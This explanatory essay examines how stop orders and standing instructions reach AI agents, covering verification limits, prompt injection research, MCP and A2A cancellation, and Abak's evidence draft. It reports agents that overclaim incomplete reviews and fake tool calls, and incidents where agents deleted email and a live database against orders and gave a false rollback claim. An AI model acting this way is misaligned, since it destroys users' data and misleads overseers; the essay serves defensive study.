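The longest input a language model accepts is its context window, measured in tokens. Take a window of one million tokens and a vocabulary of 200,000 different tokens. The number of inputs that fill the window is

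$$200{,}000^{1{,}000{,}000} = \left(10^{5.30103}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{5{,}301{,}030}.$$

Shorter inputs add only about one part in 200,000 to the total. The total exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly $10^{80}$, so no model checker will ever check these inputs one at a time.

The number is still finite, and proofs routinely cover sets this large. A file of one million bytes can have $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ different contents, about $10^{2.4 \text{ million}}$, and Huggins's proof covers all of them and every longer file. A proof can treat transfers that differ only in their text as one case because the text never affects what Kermit's programs do next. Abdulla and Jonsson similarly handled infinitely many queue contents by letting short queues represent longer ones.

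A grouping like this works only if the states in each group either all have the property of interest or all lack it, and the rules show which groups can follow which. For the stop gate, the groups are RUNNING and STOPPED. For a language model that has read a stop order, the natural groups would be "has understood the stop order" and "has not", but nobody knows how to sort the model's inputs, or the numbers it computes from them, into those groups.

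One could define the first group by behaviour, as the inputs after which the model requests no further action, whatever text follows, until a "resume" arrives. This definition is exact, but checking a single input against it means considering every text that could follow, which brings back the enormous number. This approach lacks a test for "understood" that, like reading the gate's mode, takes much less computation than running the model on everything.

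### What verifiers can prove about neural networks today

There is a yearly competition for software that proves theorems about neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest round. Each problem consists of a network, a region of possible inputs and a condition on the output. The software must either prove that the condition holds everywhere in the region or produce an input that violates it. The most successful tools calculate limits on the values that each layer can produce. If the limits on the final output are too loose to show whether the condition holds, the tools split the problem into smaller ones and try again.

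The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A language model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, is about 58 times as large.

The competition's one benchmark about language is much smaller. Another model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units then sorts the sentence into one of two classes. One version concerns people asking a chatbot whether it is human. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained them all in the 30-dimensional space. The task is to prove that the network assigns the right class to every point in the box.

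Someone could build a verified recogniser for rewordings of "stop" in this way. But the box is only a substitute for the sentence's meaning, so a rewording can fall outside it and have no guarantee. The proof also does not cover the model that produces the 30 numbers. Nobody has proposed an equivalent box for an agent that reads and writes at length.

Proofs are hard to obtain even for modest networks trained to make verification easier. On six such image classifiers, the winning tool exceeded the 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 questions. Two of the better-known entrants also gave 94 and 58 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so a verifier belongs in the trusted base here as well. Some tools offer a statistical method that works better on large networks, but Ladner and colleagues note that its guarantees are only probabilistic.

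### Instructions and data in one stream

Kermit encodes files so that nothing in them can look like a signal to the receiver. An application built on a language model instead joins the overseer's instructions, the user's request and any documents into one sequence of tokens, with markers between them. The model uses a single table to convert each token into a vector (a list of numbers), so the word "stop" starts as the same vector in an overseer's order and in a customer's complaint.

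Software can keep the markers out of the documents, much as Kermit keeps Control-A out of the data. The receiving end is weaker, because a language model has only a learned tendency to treat marked text differently, while Kermit's receiver follows a fixed rule. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured this tendency through the models' internal representations of who is speaking. When the researchers put text in the style of an AI assistant between the markers for a tool's output, it still registered as the assistant's own words at 85% to 98%. Writing style influenced these representations far more than the markers did.

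Prompt injection exploits this weakness, but a model can make the same mistake without an attacker, by carrying out a harmless instruction in material it was only supposed to work on. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, give the example of an email assistant told to summarise messages and never obey requests in them. When a colleague who was planning a team event asked the reader to confirm receipt, the model sent the confirmation.

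The agent that moves customer records could have the same problem. One record might contain the note "stop processing this account", and another might contain "deletion approved". If the model decides what counts as an order, the first note could lead it to halt the job for no reason, and the second could lead it to destroy data.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training can never remove this risk entirely. They consider the best possible detector that has to tell trusted from untrusted text using only the model's internal vectors. If both kinds of text are equally common, its error rate is

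$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV}).$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 1 if the two kinds of text never produce the same vector, and 0 if they produce every vector equally often. At a TV of 0.98, even the best detector is wrong 1% of the time.

For the vectors of single tokens, TV must be below 1, because orders and documents use many of the same words. Deeper in the model, the vectors also reflect the surrounding text and the markers. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the vectors for orders and documents still overlap there, so this part of the argument could fail for a particular model. Their other argument is stronger. Training uses a finite number of examples, but the same request can be encoded in unlimited ways, so good results on the examples can't guarantee good results on the rest. Neither argument shows how often a model will fail.

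The theorem does not apply to systems in which a separate program, such as an enforcement point, decides what the model may do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists such programs among promising directions and describes markers and role labels as useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

### How well models separate the two

Zverev and colleagues measured separation by inserting a small, unrelated request into a task, either among the instructions or in the text to be processed, and comparing the results. In one example, the task is to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the request is "Tell me what a group of crows is called." The model should answer the request when it is among the instructions but treat it as part of the text when it is in the passage. The word "murder" in the output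 shows that the model answered, since it is very unlikely to appear otherwise.

Of the requests a model answers when they are among the instructions, the separation score is the share it does not answer when they are in the data. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 requests placed among the instructions, and still answers 600 of those 800 when they are in the data. Its separation score is 200/800, or 25%. Its utility score, the share of all requests it answers when they are among the instructions, is 800/1,000, or 80%.

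The researchers ran nine models on 9,160 such cases. The table gives the separation scores for five of the models, before and after two of the remedies the researchers tried.

| Model | No remedy | Best prompt wording | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | not tested |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | not tested |
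| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% |

Further training lowered average utility from 67.8% to 50.0% across the seven models that received it, so part of the improvement came from models ignoring legitimate requests as well as stray ones. Without a remedy, the more capable model in a family tended to score lower. Zverev and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can do both the assigned task and the stray one, while a weaker model can do only one.

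These models are now old, and the test was somewhat unfair to them because it put the data in the user's turn, which developers train chat models to answer. GPT-4 also helped to write the test cases, which may have raised its score. *SecOPD* (2026) points out that searching for a word can overcount obeyed requests, since the word may be part of a longer word or the model may quote the stray request without obeying it. So the low scores in the first column are probably too low, but GPT-4 still obeyed hundreds of stray requests with its best prompt.

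### Changes to the model and its training

A more thorough remedy is to change how the model represents data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vector of every data token. It groups the vector's numbers into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The word "stop" then has a different vector in an order than in a document. The surrounding software decides which tokens to rotate, so nothing written in a document can undo the rotation. The rotation serves a similar purpose to Kermit's `#` prefix.

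After ordinary training on about 52,000 examples, none of them attacks, the separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for the same models with markers and a warning in the prompt. Prompt injections also succeeded less often on all four test sets.

| Test set | Markers and a warning | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks similar to the training format | 45.6% | 28.1% |
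| StruQ, other attacks | 45% | 36% |

Kermit's prefix never fails on an undamaged line, because the receiver handles it by a fixed rule. ASIDE gives the model a reliable label, but the model has to learn how to use it, and in these tests it learned this only partly.

Other researchers train models to rank the sources of their input. *IH-Challenge* (2026) uses four levels, from highest to lowest: system instructions, developer instructions, user instructions and tool output. An attacking model writes low-ranking messages that conflict with a high-ranking instruction, and a short program checks whether the trained model's answer still obeys that instruction. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) instead builds its training examples from pairs of ordinary text-processing instructions.

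In the coding tasks of *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), accuracy fell by 6.8% to 24.1%, depending on the model, between tasks with 6 priority levels and tasks with 12. The number of levels may not be the main cause, because the 12-level tasks also contained more instructions and up to 11 conflicts, while the 6-level tasks contained no conflicts. A control channel can avoid most of this problem because it needs only two levels, one for the overseer and one for everything else.

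### Whether an instruction lasts

An overseer might tell the agent at the start of a long job never to touch the billing table. The order may be hundreds of messages back by the time it matters.

*Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the opening instructions lose influence as the context grows, because their length is fixed and their share of the context shrinks. Instructions of 2,000 tokens make up 20% of a 10,000-token context but only 0.2% of a million-token context. Their influence doesn't necessarily shrink at the same rate, however, because models learn to give some tokens much more weight than others.

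Measurements of recall are more encouraging. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models key facts and instructions, followed by up to 200 turns of distracting conversation. Performance stayed nearly perfect, although the researchers had expected the models to start forgetting after a few dozen turns. DeepSeek's model still recalled all 12 facts at the end. The conversation always fit within the context window, so the original text remained in the input throughout.

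*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) studies constraints on style, content and format that must stay in force throughout a conversation. It uses ordinary social pressure from a user who wants an exception, rather than attacks. The paper treats the failures as a problem of applying the constraint rather than finding it in the context. An agent may come under similar pressure when a colleague asks it to "just fix this one billing record".

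Applications also drop or summarise old messages to save space, which can remove the instruction altogether. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that stores lasting instructions separately from the conversation. Without this store, the system's score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95. Since the system leaves out old turns that seem irrelevant to the current question, much of the fall presumably came from instructions that never reached the model.

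Ordinary software can prevent that last kind of loss by adding the standing orders to every input and checking that they are there, but it cannot make the model apply them. For an order as definite as the one about the billing table, the enforcement point can block any action that names the table.

### The same question more than once

A language model may not obey the same order every time, because most applications choose each token partly at random. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in families of four close variants.

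The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to succeed on every repeated try and variant. Among all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The questions are harder for models than everyday ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of five models had got wrong. Pictures also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, whereas a stop order is text. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would ignore "stop", but they do show that a single success rate can mislead. If a model had a 97% chance of following each order, independently of the others, its chance of following 100 in a row would be $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%.

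Retrying after an error, as Kermit does, would often work with a language model too, since the five best models reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough. Kermit retries when the check value does not match, but a model's wrong answer has no such signal, so something outside the model has to detect that the order had no effect.

### Messages with a guaranteed form

Software can guarantee that even an unreliable model's messages are well formed. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token. With constrained decoding, the software first removes every token that could not lead to a permitted message.

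Suppose an agent is allowed to report only "running", "waiting" or "stopped", each of which is a single token. It has received a stop order, but its last batch is still in progress.

| Next token | Probability from the model | Probability after the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| "Still" | 60% | 0% |
| "I" | 25% | 0% |
| "stopped" | 10% | 67% |
| "running" | 5% | 33% |

A short proof of the guarantee uses the invariant that the text so far is always the beginning of some permitted message. The invariant holds when the text is empty, and the software allows only tokens that preserve it. When the message ends, it is therefore one of the permitted ones. The proof does not depend on the model's probabilities, so the guarantee holds for any model, provided no length limit cuts the message short.

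The example also shows how the constraint can produce a false report. Without it, the model would most likely have written something like "Still finishing the last batch", which is true. The constraint turned this into a report of "stopped" two times out of three. A fourth option, such as "stopping", would help, much as the Philips protocol needed its "don't know". But the designer has to think of the missing option, and the model may still not choose it when it applies.

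### Whether a model's reports are true

The last example concerns a single word, but agents also write longer accounts of their work. A reliable channel delivers these accounts intact whether or not they are true.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files. The tasks included checking mathematical proofs and deciding whether payment software was ready for release. All the files fitted in the models' context windows, and the prompts put no pressure on the agents to hide anything. The researchers used the log of each run to determine which files the agent had opened, and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line that occurred only in that file. A language model then compared the agent's report with this record.

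| Outcome | Runs | Share of the incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 | |
| Incomplete review, and the report disclosed it | 152 | 19.6% |
| Incomplete review, and the report left it out | 213 | 27.5% |
| Incomplete review, and the report claimed to be complete | 409 | 52.8% |

67.9% of the reviews were incomplete, and 80.4% of the incomplete ones came with a misleading report. That rate ranged across models from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models in the same family were not more honest about incomplete work. When the researchers required six of the models to delegate part of the work to other agents, the agents opened more files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap.

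The false claims mattered because the agents that made them missed more of the faults that the researchers had planted in the files. They missed 58%, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that disclosed their gaps missed 77%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues chose large, complex sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates do not apply to agents' work in general. They suspect, but did not test, that training rewards reports that look complete when the grader cannot see whether the work was done. They note that OpenAI had earlier tried to correct false claims by rewarding a model for admitting failure on impossible tasks, and that its later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

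*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies the false claims that programming agents make. Overstated success accounts for 235 claims, or 69.3% of those studied. In one case, an agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had taken every step it reported, but had uploaded the work to a different place from the one the request was tracking, so the person who asked for it had received nothing. An acknowledgement in Kermit can similarly mislead if someone takes "packet received" to mean "file saved".

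Software can check claims about actions against a log, as long as the agent cannot alter the log. This condition matters in practice, since in one incident that Smyth and colleagues mention, at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

A model's account of its reasoning is harder to check. Studies cited by Smyth and colleagues found that a model's written explanation can omit what led to its answer. An overseer who asks why the agent deleted a record may therefore receive a plausible reason that played no part in the decision, and cannot detect this from a log of the agent's actions.

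### What a narrow interface covers

Designers who favour formal proof have a good reply to much of this evidence. If the model can act only through the typed action interface, a proof like the one for the stop gate doesn't depend on the model's inner states, so nobody needs to test whether the model has understood the stop order. The gate allows the same actions even if prompt injection changes which ones the model requests.

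This reply covers some of the properties an overseer wants and leaves others to measurement.

| Desired property | What can support it |
|---|---|
| No action follows once a stop takes effect | A proof about the enforcement point |
| Each deletion has its own approval | A proof, if only the overseer can send approvals |
| The status "stopped" is true | A proof, if the enforcement point issues the status and controls every effect |
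| The agent's account of its work is true | Comparison with a log, or measured error rates |
| The agent is "more careful with the old records" when asked | Measured rates |
| The agent does its job well | Measured rates |

In the second row, the overseer approves a deletion after reading a description of it. If the model writes that description, "remove temporary files" could refer to the customer records. The proof would still hold, because an approval did come before the deletion. To prevent this, ordinary software has to write the request from the action itself, including the name of the database table and the number of rows to be deleted.

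Even then, the overseer has to judge whether the deletion is a good idea, and may rely on the agent's own account, which the interface cannot make accurate.

### What measured rates can support

Experiments can study properties that nobody knows how to define formally. Smyth and colleagues, for example, counted reports that contradicted the log without needing a theory of honesty. Experiments can also show whether a remedy works, as the comparison between ASIDE and ordinary markers does, and reveal failures that no model of the system includes.

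Experiments provide only weak evidence that a failure is very rare. If a system fails independently with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$. A perfect score on 9,160 test cases, the number Zverev and colleagues used, would therefore be compatible with a failure rate of about one in 3,000.

Industrial safety channels have to keep dangerous failures below $10^{-9}$ per hour. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A million copies of an agent running in parallel could complete those hours in about four months, but the result would apply only to the model version and mix of tasks tested.

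An average is even less reassuring against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random. If 1% of prompt injection attempts succeed, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The proof about the stop gate also covers the worst case. It stays valid when the company replaces the model, whereas the rates must be measured again.

A designer can use both tests and proof for the same stop order. Suppose tests show that the agent finishes its current batch and closes its files properly in 97% of stops. If the model alone were responsible for stopping, the other 3% could include an agent that continued to delete records. If a formally verified gate controls every effect, those cases leave a half-moved batch for someone to repair, and the 3% is an estimate of how often repairs will be needed.

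## Stop and cancel instructions in deployed AI agents

The stop gate works only if it receives the stop instruction in a form it recognises. In deployed agents, this depends on the cancellation rules of the agents' protocols and on the software that reads the overseer's messages.

MCP and A2A can both use JSON-RPC, a common format for requests and replies. JSON-RPC has no standard way to cancel a request, as the Agent Client Protocol project points out, so each protocol needs its own cancellation rules.

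### Cancelling a request in MCP

In MCP, the client is the application that runs the agent, and the server is a tool such as a database. A cancellation ends work that the agent has started on a server, but it does not stop the agent, which can go on to its next request.

The current rules are in *Cancellation* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification dated 28 July. Only the client may cancel a request, whereas the 2025 version of *Cancellation* let either side do so. Over HTTP, the client cancels by closing the connection on which it was waiting for the answer. The server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation, so an accidental disconnection also cancels the request. Without HTTP, the client sends a message with the request's number and, optionally, a reason.

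After receiving a cancellation, the server should stop work on the request and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if it does not recognise the request, has already finished or cannot cancel that kind of work. It never acknowledges a cancellation, and the specification describes these messages as "fire and forget".

Suppose an agent has asked a database tool to delete 50,000 old records, and the client sends a cancellation message. The client receives no response if the server stops, and none until the deletion is complete if the server cannot cancel it. In the second case, the server may then send its normal response, but the client should ignore any response to a cancelled request. A client that follows this rule discards the only message that would show that the records were deleted.

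### Cancelling a task in A2A

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets a client with valid credentials and permission ask a remote agent to cancel a task by sending the task's number. The agent tries to cancel the task, but success "is not guaranteed". It must reply with either the task's updated state or an error.

| Question | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Who may cancel? | The client that made the request | A client with permission to access the task |
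| Must the receiver stop? | It should, with exceptions | It must try, but may fail |
| What comes back? | Nothing | The task's state or an error |
| What if the work finishes first? | The server may ignore the cancellation, and the client should ignore a late response | The client receives a "not cancelable" error |

A client that doesn't receive a reply can safely send the cancel request again, as a Kermit sender would, because repeated cancellations have the same effect as one. But the server may answer the second request with "task not found" if it has already cancelled the task and deleted its record. Servers should also give this answer for tasks that the client is not allowed to see. An overseer's software therefore cannot tell from "not found" alone whether the request succeeded or went to the wrong place.

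The "not cancelable" error is ambiguous too. It normally means that the task has already ended, but the code of one published server, listed by Glama, returns it for every existing task without trying to cancel anything. A client that receives the error therefore has to request the task's state separately to learn whether the task is still running.

### Seven facts about a stop order

*Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) proposes rules for distinguishing such cases. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's standards. One independent researcher wrote the draft, which is not a standard and expires on 8 March 2027.

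Abak distinguishes seven facts that people often describe with a single word, such as "sent" or "stopped". The examples below concern the agent that moves customer records.

| | Fact | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone decided on the control | The overseer decides to stop the agent |
| 2 | Software constructed and emitted the instruction | The overseer's software issues order 12 |
| 3 | The instruction left the sender's control | Order 12 leaves the overseer's network |
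| 4 | The rules identified this enforcement point as a required recipient | The database gate is on the list for stop orders |
| 5 | The enforcement point received and matched the instruction | The gate reads order 12 and recognises it |
| 6 | The enforcement point applied or refused it | The gate switches to STOPPED |
| 7 | Someone observed the intended effect | The database's log shows no further changes by the agent |

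Evidence for one fact does not establish a later one. For example, the return of Anthropic's interrupt call confirms that the service has queued the message, but does not establish fact 5. Under Abak's rules, a queue's acceptance of a message counts as receipt only if someone has stated why the two are equivalent.

The enforcement point matches an instruction by comparing its number and its digest, a short value computed from the instruction's content. An acknowledgement must carry both, so an acknowledgement of "pause" cannot be mistaken for one of "stop", even if a programming error gave both instructions the same number.

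A step may have succeeded even if no receipt arrives. The order may have been lost, but the receipt may also be late, or the program that records receipts may have crashed. The Philips protocol reports "don't know" for the same reason.

For fact 6, Abak requires at least four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| APPLIED | The enforcement point reports that it applied the order | The gate switches to STOPPED |
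| REFUSED | It deliberately did not apply the order | The sender has no authority over this agent |
| NO_EFFECT | It processed the order, but nothing changed | The job had already finished |
| UNKNOWN | It cannot support any of the other three | It crashed while applying the order |

Missing evidence must never count as APPLIED. By this standard, MCP's cancellation messages give the client nothing to record, while A2A's "not cancelable" error can mean either REFUSED or NO_EFFECT. The difference matters to an overseer because the work is still running if the outcome is REFUSED and already over if it is NO_EFFECT.

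### One order and three enforcement points

Suppose the agent can act through three routes: a gate in front of the database, a scheduler that runs long jobs on a second server, and a gateway to other agents. The overseer sends order 12 to all three at 10:00, and the software that compiles the report collects evidence until 10:01.

| Enforcement point | Evidence by 10:01 | Delivery | Outcome | Observed effect |
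|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database gate | "Received and applied" | Confirmed | APPLIED | Unknown |
| Job scheduler | "Received" | Confirmed | UNKNOWN | Unknown |
| Agent gateway | None | Unconfirmed | UNKNOWN | Unknown |

Even the first row does not establish fact 7, because APPLIED is the gate's own report. An independent observer would have to look for an effect, for instance by checking that the database recorded no changes by the agent between 10:01 and 10:06.

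| Statement | May the software report it? |
|---|---|
| "The database gate reports that it applied order 12" | Yes |
| "The scheduler received order 12, with an unknown outcome" | Yes |
| "The gateway had not confirmed receipt by 10:01" | Yes |
| "The gateway never received order 12" | No, because silence does not prove this |
| "The stop order failed" | No, because there is no positive evidence of a failure |
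| "The agent has stopped" | No, because two of the three routes may still be open |

The overall result is inconclusive. If a receipt from the gateway arrives at 10:02, delivery to the gateway can be listed as confirmed in a new report, but the 10:01 report should remain on file. The outcomes at the scheduler and the gateway would still be unknown.

The software has to fix the list of required recipients before it reads the receipts. If it built the list from the replies, the report would omit the silent gateway and show delivery to two points out of two. Abak therefore requires the number of expected deliveries, three in this case, to equal the two confirmed plus the one unconfirmed.

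A complete list does not prove that the agent has no fourth route. Moon and Varshney's proof also assumes that there are no other routes, which they call effect exclusivity. Abak's rules let the software report that all the listed points confirmed delivery, but it needs separate evidence to claim that those points cover every route.

Suppose the agent sent a deletion through the gate at 9:59:59 and the database is still processing it when the gate stops. The outcome APPLIED does not mean that the deletion was blocked. The report has to list the deletion separately and mark its result as unknown until the database returns one.

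Under the draft, the operator decides what to do about the gateway. A gateway with a lease would stop by itself when permission expired; otherwise, somebody has to retry the order or cut the connection. The draft lists only partial implementations by Abak, so there is no evidence yet of how well the scheme works for operators, but the draft is still a useful checklist for past failures.

### The OpenClaw agent that kept deleting email

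Summer Yue works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. In February 2026, she asked an OpenClaw agent on her Mac mini to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot, which shows that she told the agent to stop three times from 6:01 to 6:03 p.m. while it kept running deletion commands. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

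Two instructions failed. The first was the standing order to wait for approval. Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more, and that the order was lost in the process. By this account, the agent had received the order intact before losing it.

Her explanation is plausible but not certain. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence against her account, because her question repeated the instruction, so the agent could agree without having had it in memory earlier. A record of the text the model received just before the first deletion would show whether the instruction was still included.

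The standing order doesn't fit neatly into Abak's list. Fact 6 is the closest match, but the list treats application as a single event, and a standing order has to be applied at every later step. The model itself was also apparently the only enforcement point for this order.

The three later messages failed for a different reason. OpenClaw's software checked for stop orders before passing messages to the model, but OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that, apart from the command `/stop`, the old code recognised only "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", and only if the word was the entire message. It therefore recognised none of Yue's messages as stop orders.

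| Yue's message | Old list | First fix | Following release |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not do that" | Not recognised | Not recognised | Recognised |
| "Stop don't do anything" | Not recognised | Recognised | Recognised |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | Not recognised | Recognised | Recognised |

The last column is based on the release notes for version 2026.2.24-beta.1, in which OpenClaw (2026) added "do not do that" as an exact phrase. Neither change mentions Yue, but the match with her wording is hard to explain unless OpenClaw was responding to her.

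If Yue was running the old code, as seems likely, her stop orders failed at fact 5. The messages arrived, but the enforcement point did not match them, so they were treated as ordinary conversation. Such messages may not reach the model promptly. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, they do not interrupt a tool call, and a message that arrives during a run goes into that run if possible and otherwise waits for it to end. It is unclear whether the model read Yue's orders before she reached the computer, so this evidence does not show that it disobeyed them.

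Public summaries don't clearly distinguish between the reasons an agent may fail to stop. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, says the agent "ignored her commands". That could mean the order was lost from memory, the software failed to recognise it, or the model read and disregarded it, and each of these failures needs a different repair.

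Fortune (2026) reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" because weeks of success with a test inbox had made her confident. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Similarly, a model checker with a small bound can miss a fault that occurs only beyond that bound.

### The Replit agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, an AI agent from the programming platform Replit deleted the live database of the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was building software with the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

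The instruction had probably reached the agent. In screenshots that Lemkin shared, described by SFist (2025), the agent wrote that it had disregarded a directive to show all proposed changes before making them, and that it had "panicked". An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, as with OpenClaw, but Lemkin's account gives some independent support. In a post reproduced by Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he complained that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes". Repeated violations are more likely if the agent was receiving the instruction and not following it than if it lost the instruction once. However, without a record of the model's input at the time, it remains possible that the instruction was missing from it.

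On this reading, the agent received the freeze but failed to apply it, which is a failure at fact 6. The design also had an earlier weakness at fact 4. Apparently no software between the agent and the live database enforced the freeze, because such software would have rejected the deletion whatever the agent had understood. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

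Afterwards, the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data, as Vanlightly recounts. He would have lost the data if he had relied on the agent's answer. Replit's documentation stated that a rollback covers database changes, according to The Stack. The agent may simply have been mistaken, and its false statement does not establish an intention to deceive, although some press accounts describe a cover-up.

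An agent can also receive an instruction intact but misread it, for instance by treating a routine order as permission to weaken the software that monitors it.

### What a verified channel would have prevented

There is no sign in either incident that the connection lost, damaged or repeated a message, so a proof like Huggins's, applied to the connection alone, would have made no difference. Proofs about an enforcement point could have helped, depending on what the designers built it to enforce.

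| Failure | Would a verified enforcement point have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw's agent deleted email without approval | Yes, if every deletion needed an approval that the software checked |
| OpenClaw's software did not recognise Yue's stop orders | Only if the specification covered the orders people actually send |
| Replit's agent changed a live database during a freeze | Yes, if all changes went through a gate that the agent could not unfreeze |
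| Replit's agent gave false information about the rollback | No, because a reliable channel delivers a false report intact |

In the first row, an approval check for deletions, like the one OpenClaw already has for commands, would have survived compaction because it is not part of the conversation. Yue would still have had to turn it on and make sure the agent had no other way to access her mailbox.

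The second row is less reassuring. Even if someone had proved that OpenClaw halts a run whenever a message consists of one of the six words on its list, the incident could still have happened. The error was in the specification, which did not account for how a worried person writes a stop instruction.

Adding phrases helps, but no list can include everything a person might type. Looser matching can mistake other messages for stop orders, such as "don't stop until the inbox is empty". A dedicated stop button avoids the problem because pressing it always sends the same order. OpenClaw's web interface has one, but Yue was using a chat application on her phone.

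The system should also confirm the order. OpenClaw's reply to `/stop` includes the number of secondary agents it has stopped, which is at least evidence for fact 6. An unrecognised phrase gets no such reply, so a user who expected one could try another command within seconds. To help users who do not know to expect a reply, the software could respond to any message that resembles a stop order with a question or a button.

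### What incident reports cannot show

As with the histories of Needham-Schroeder and WPA2, readers can't work out a failure rate from these incidents. The number of reports also depends on how many stop orders people send and what share of the failures they notice and report.

| Failure rate | Failures | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 5 million | 2 | All | 2 |

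Two reports are compatible with either row, although the failure rates differ by a factor of 5,000.

Probably only a small and uneven share of these failures is reported. Yue was watching her screen, and her work as a safety researcher made her case newsworthy. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists one press report about it, and the database's editors created the entry on 18 June, nearly four months after the event. No database would record a case where someone left an agent running overnight and never missed the messages it deleted, or one where an agent broke a freeze without damaging anything.

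Companies could measure the failure rate better by counting every order and its outcome, as Abak's rules would require, but the count would include only messages that the software recognised as orders. A log of stop orders from Yue's evening would probably omit all three of her messages and so show no failures.
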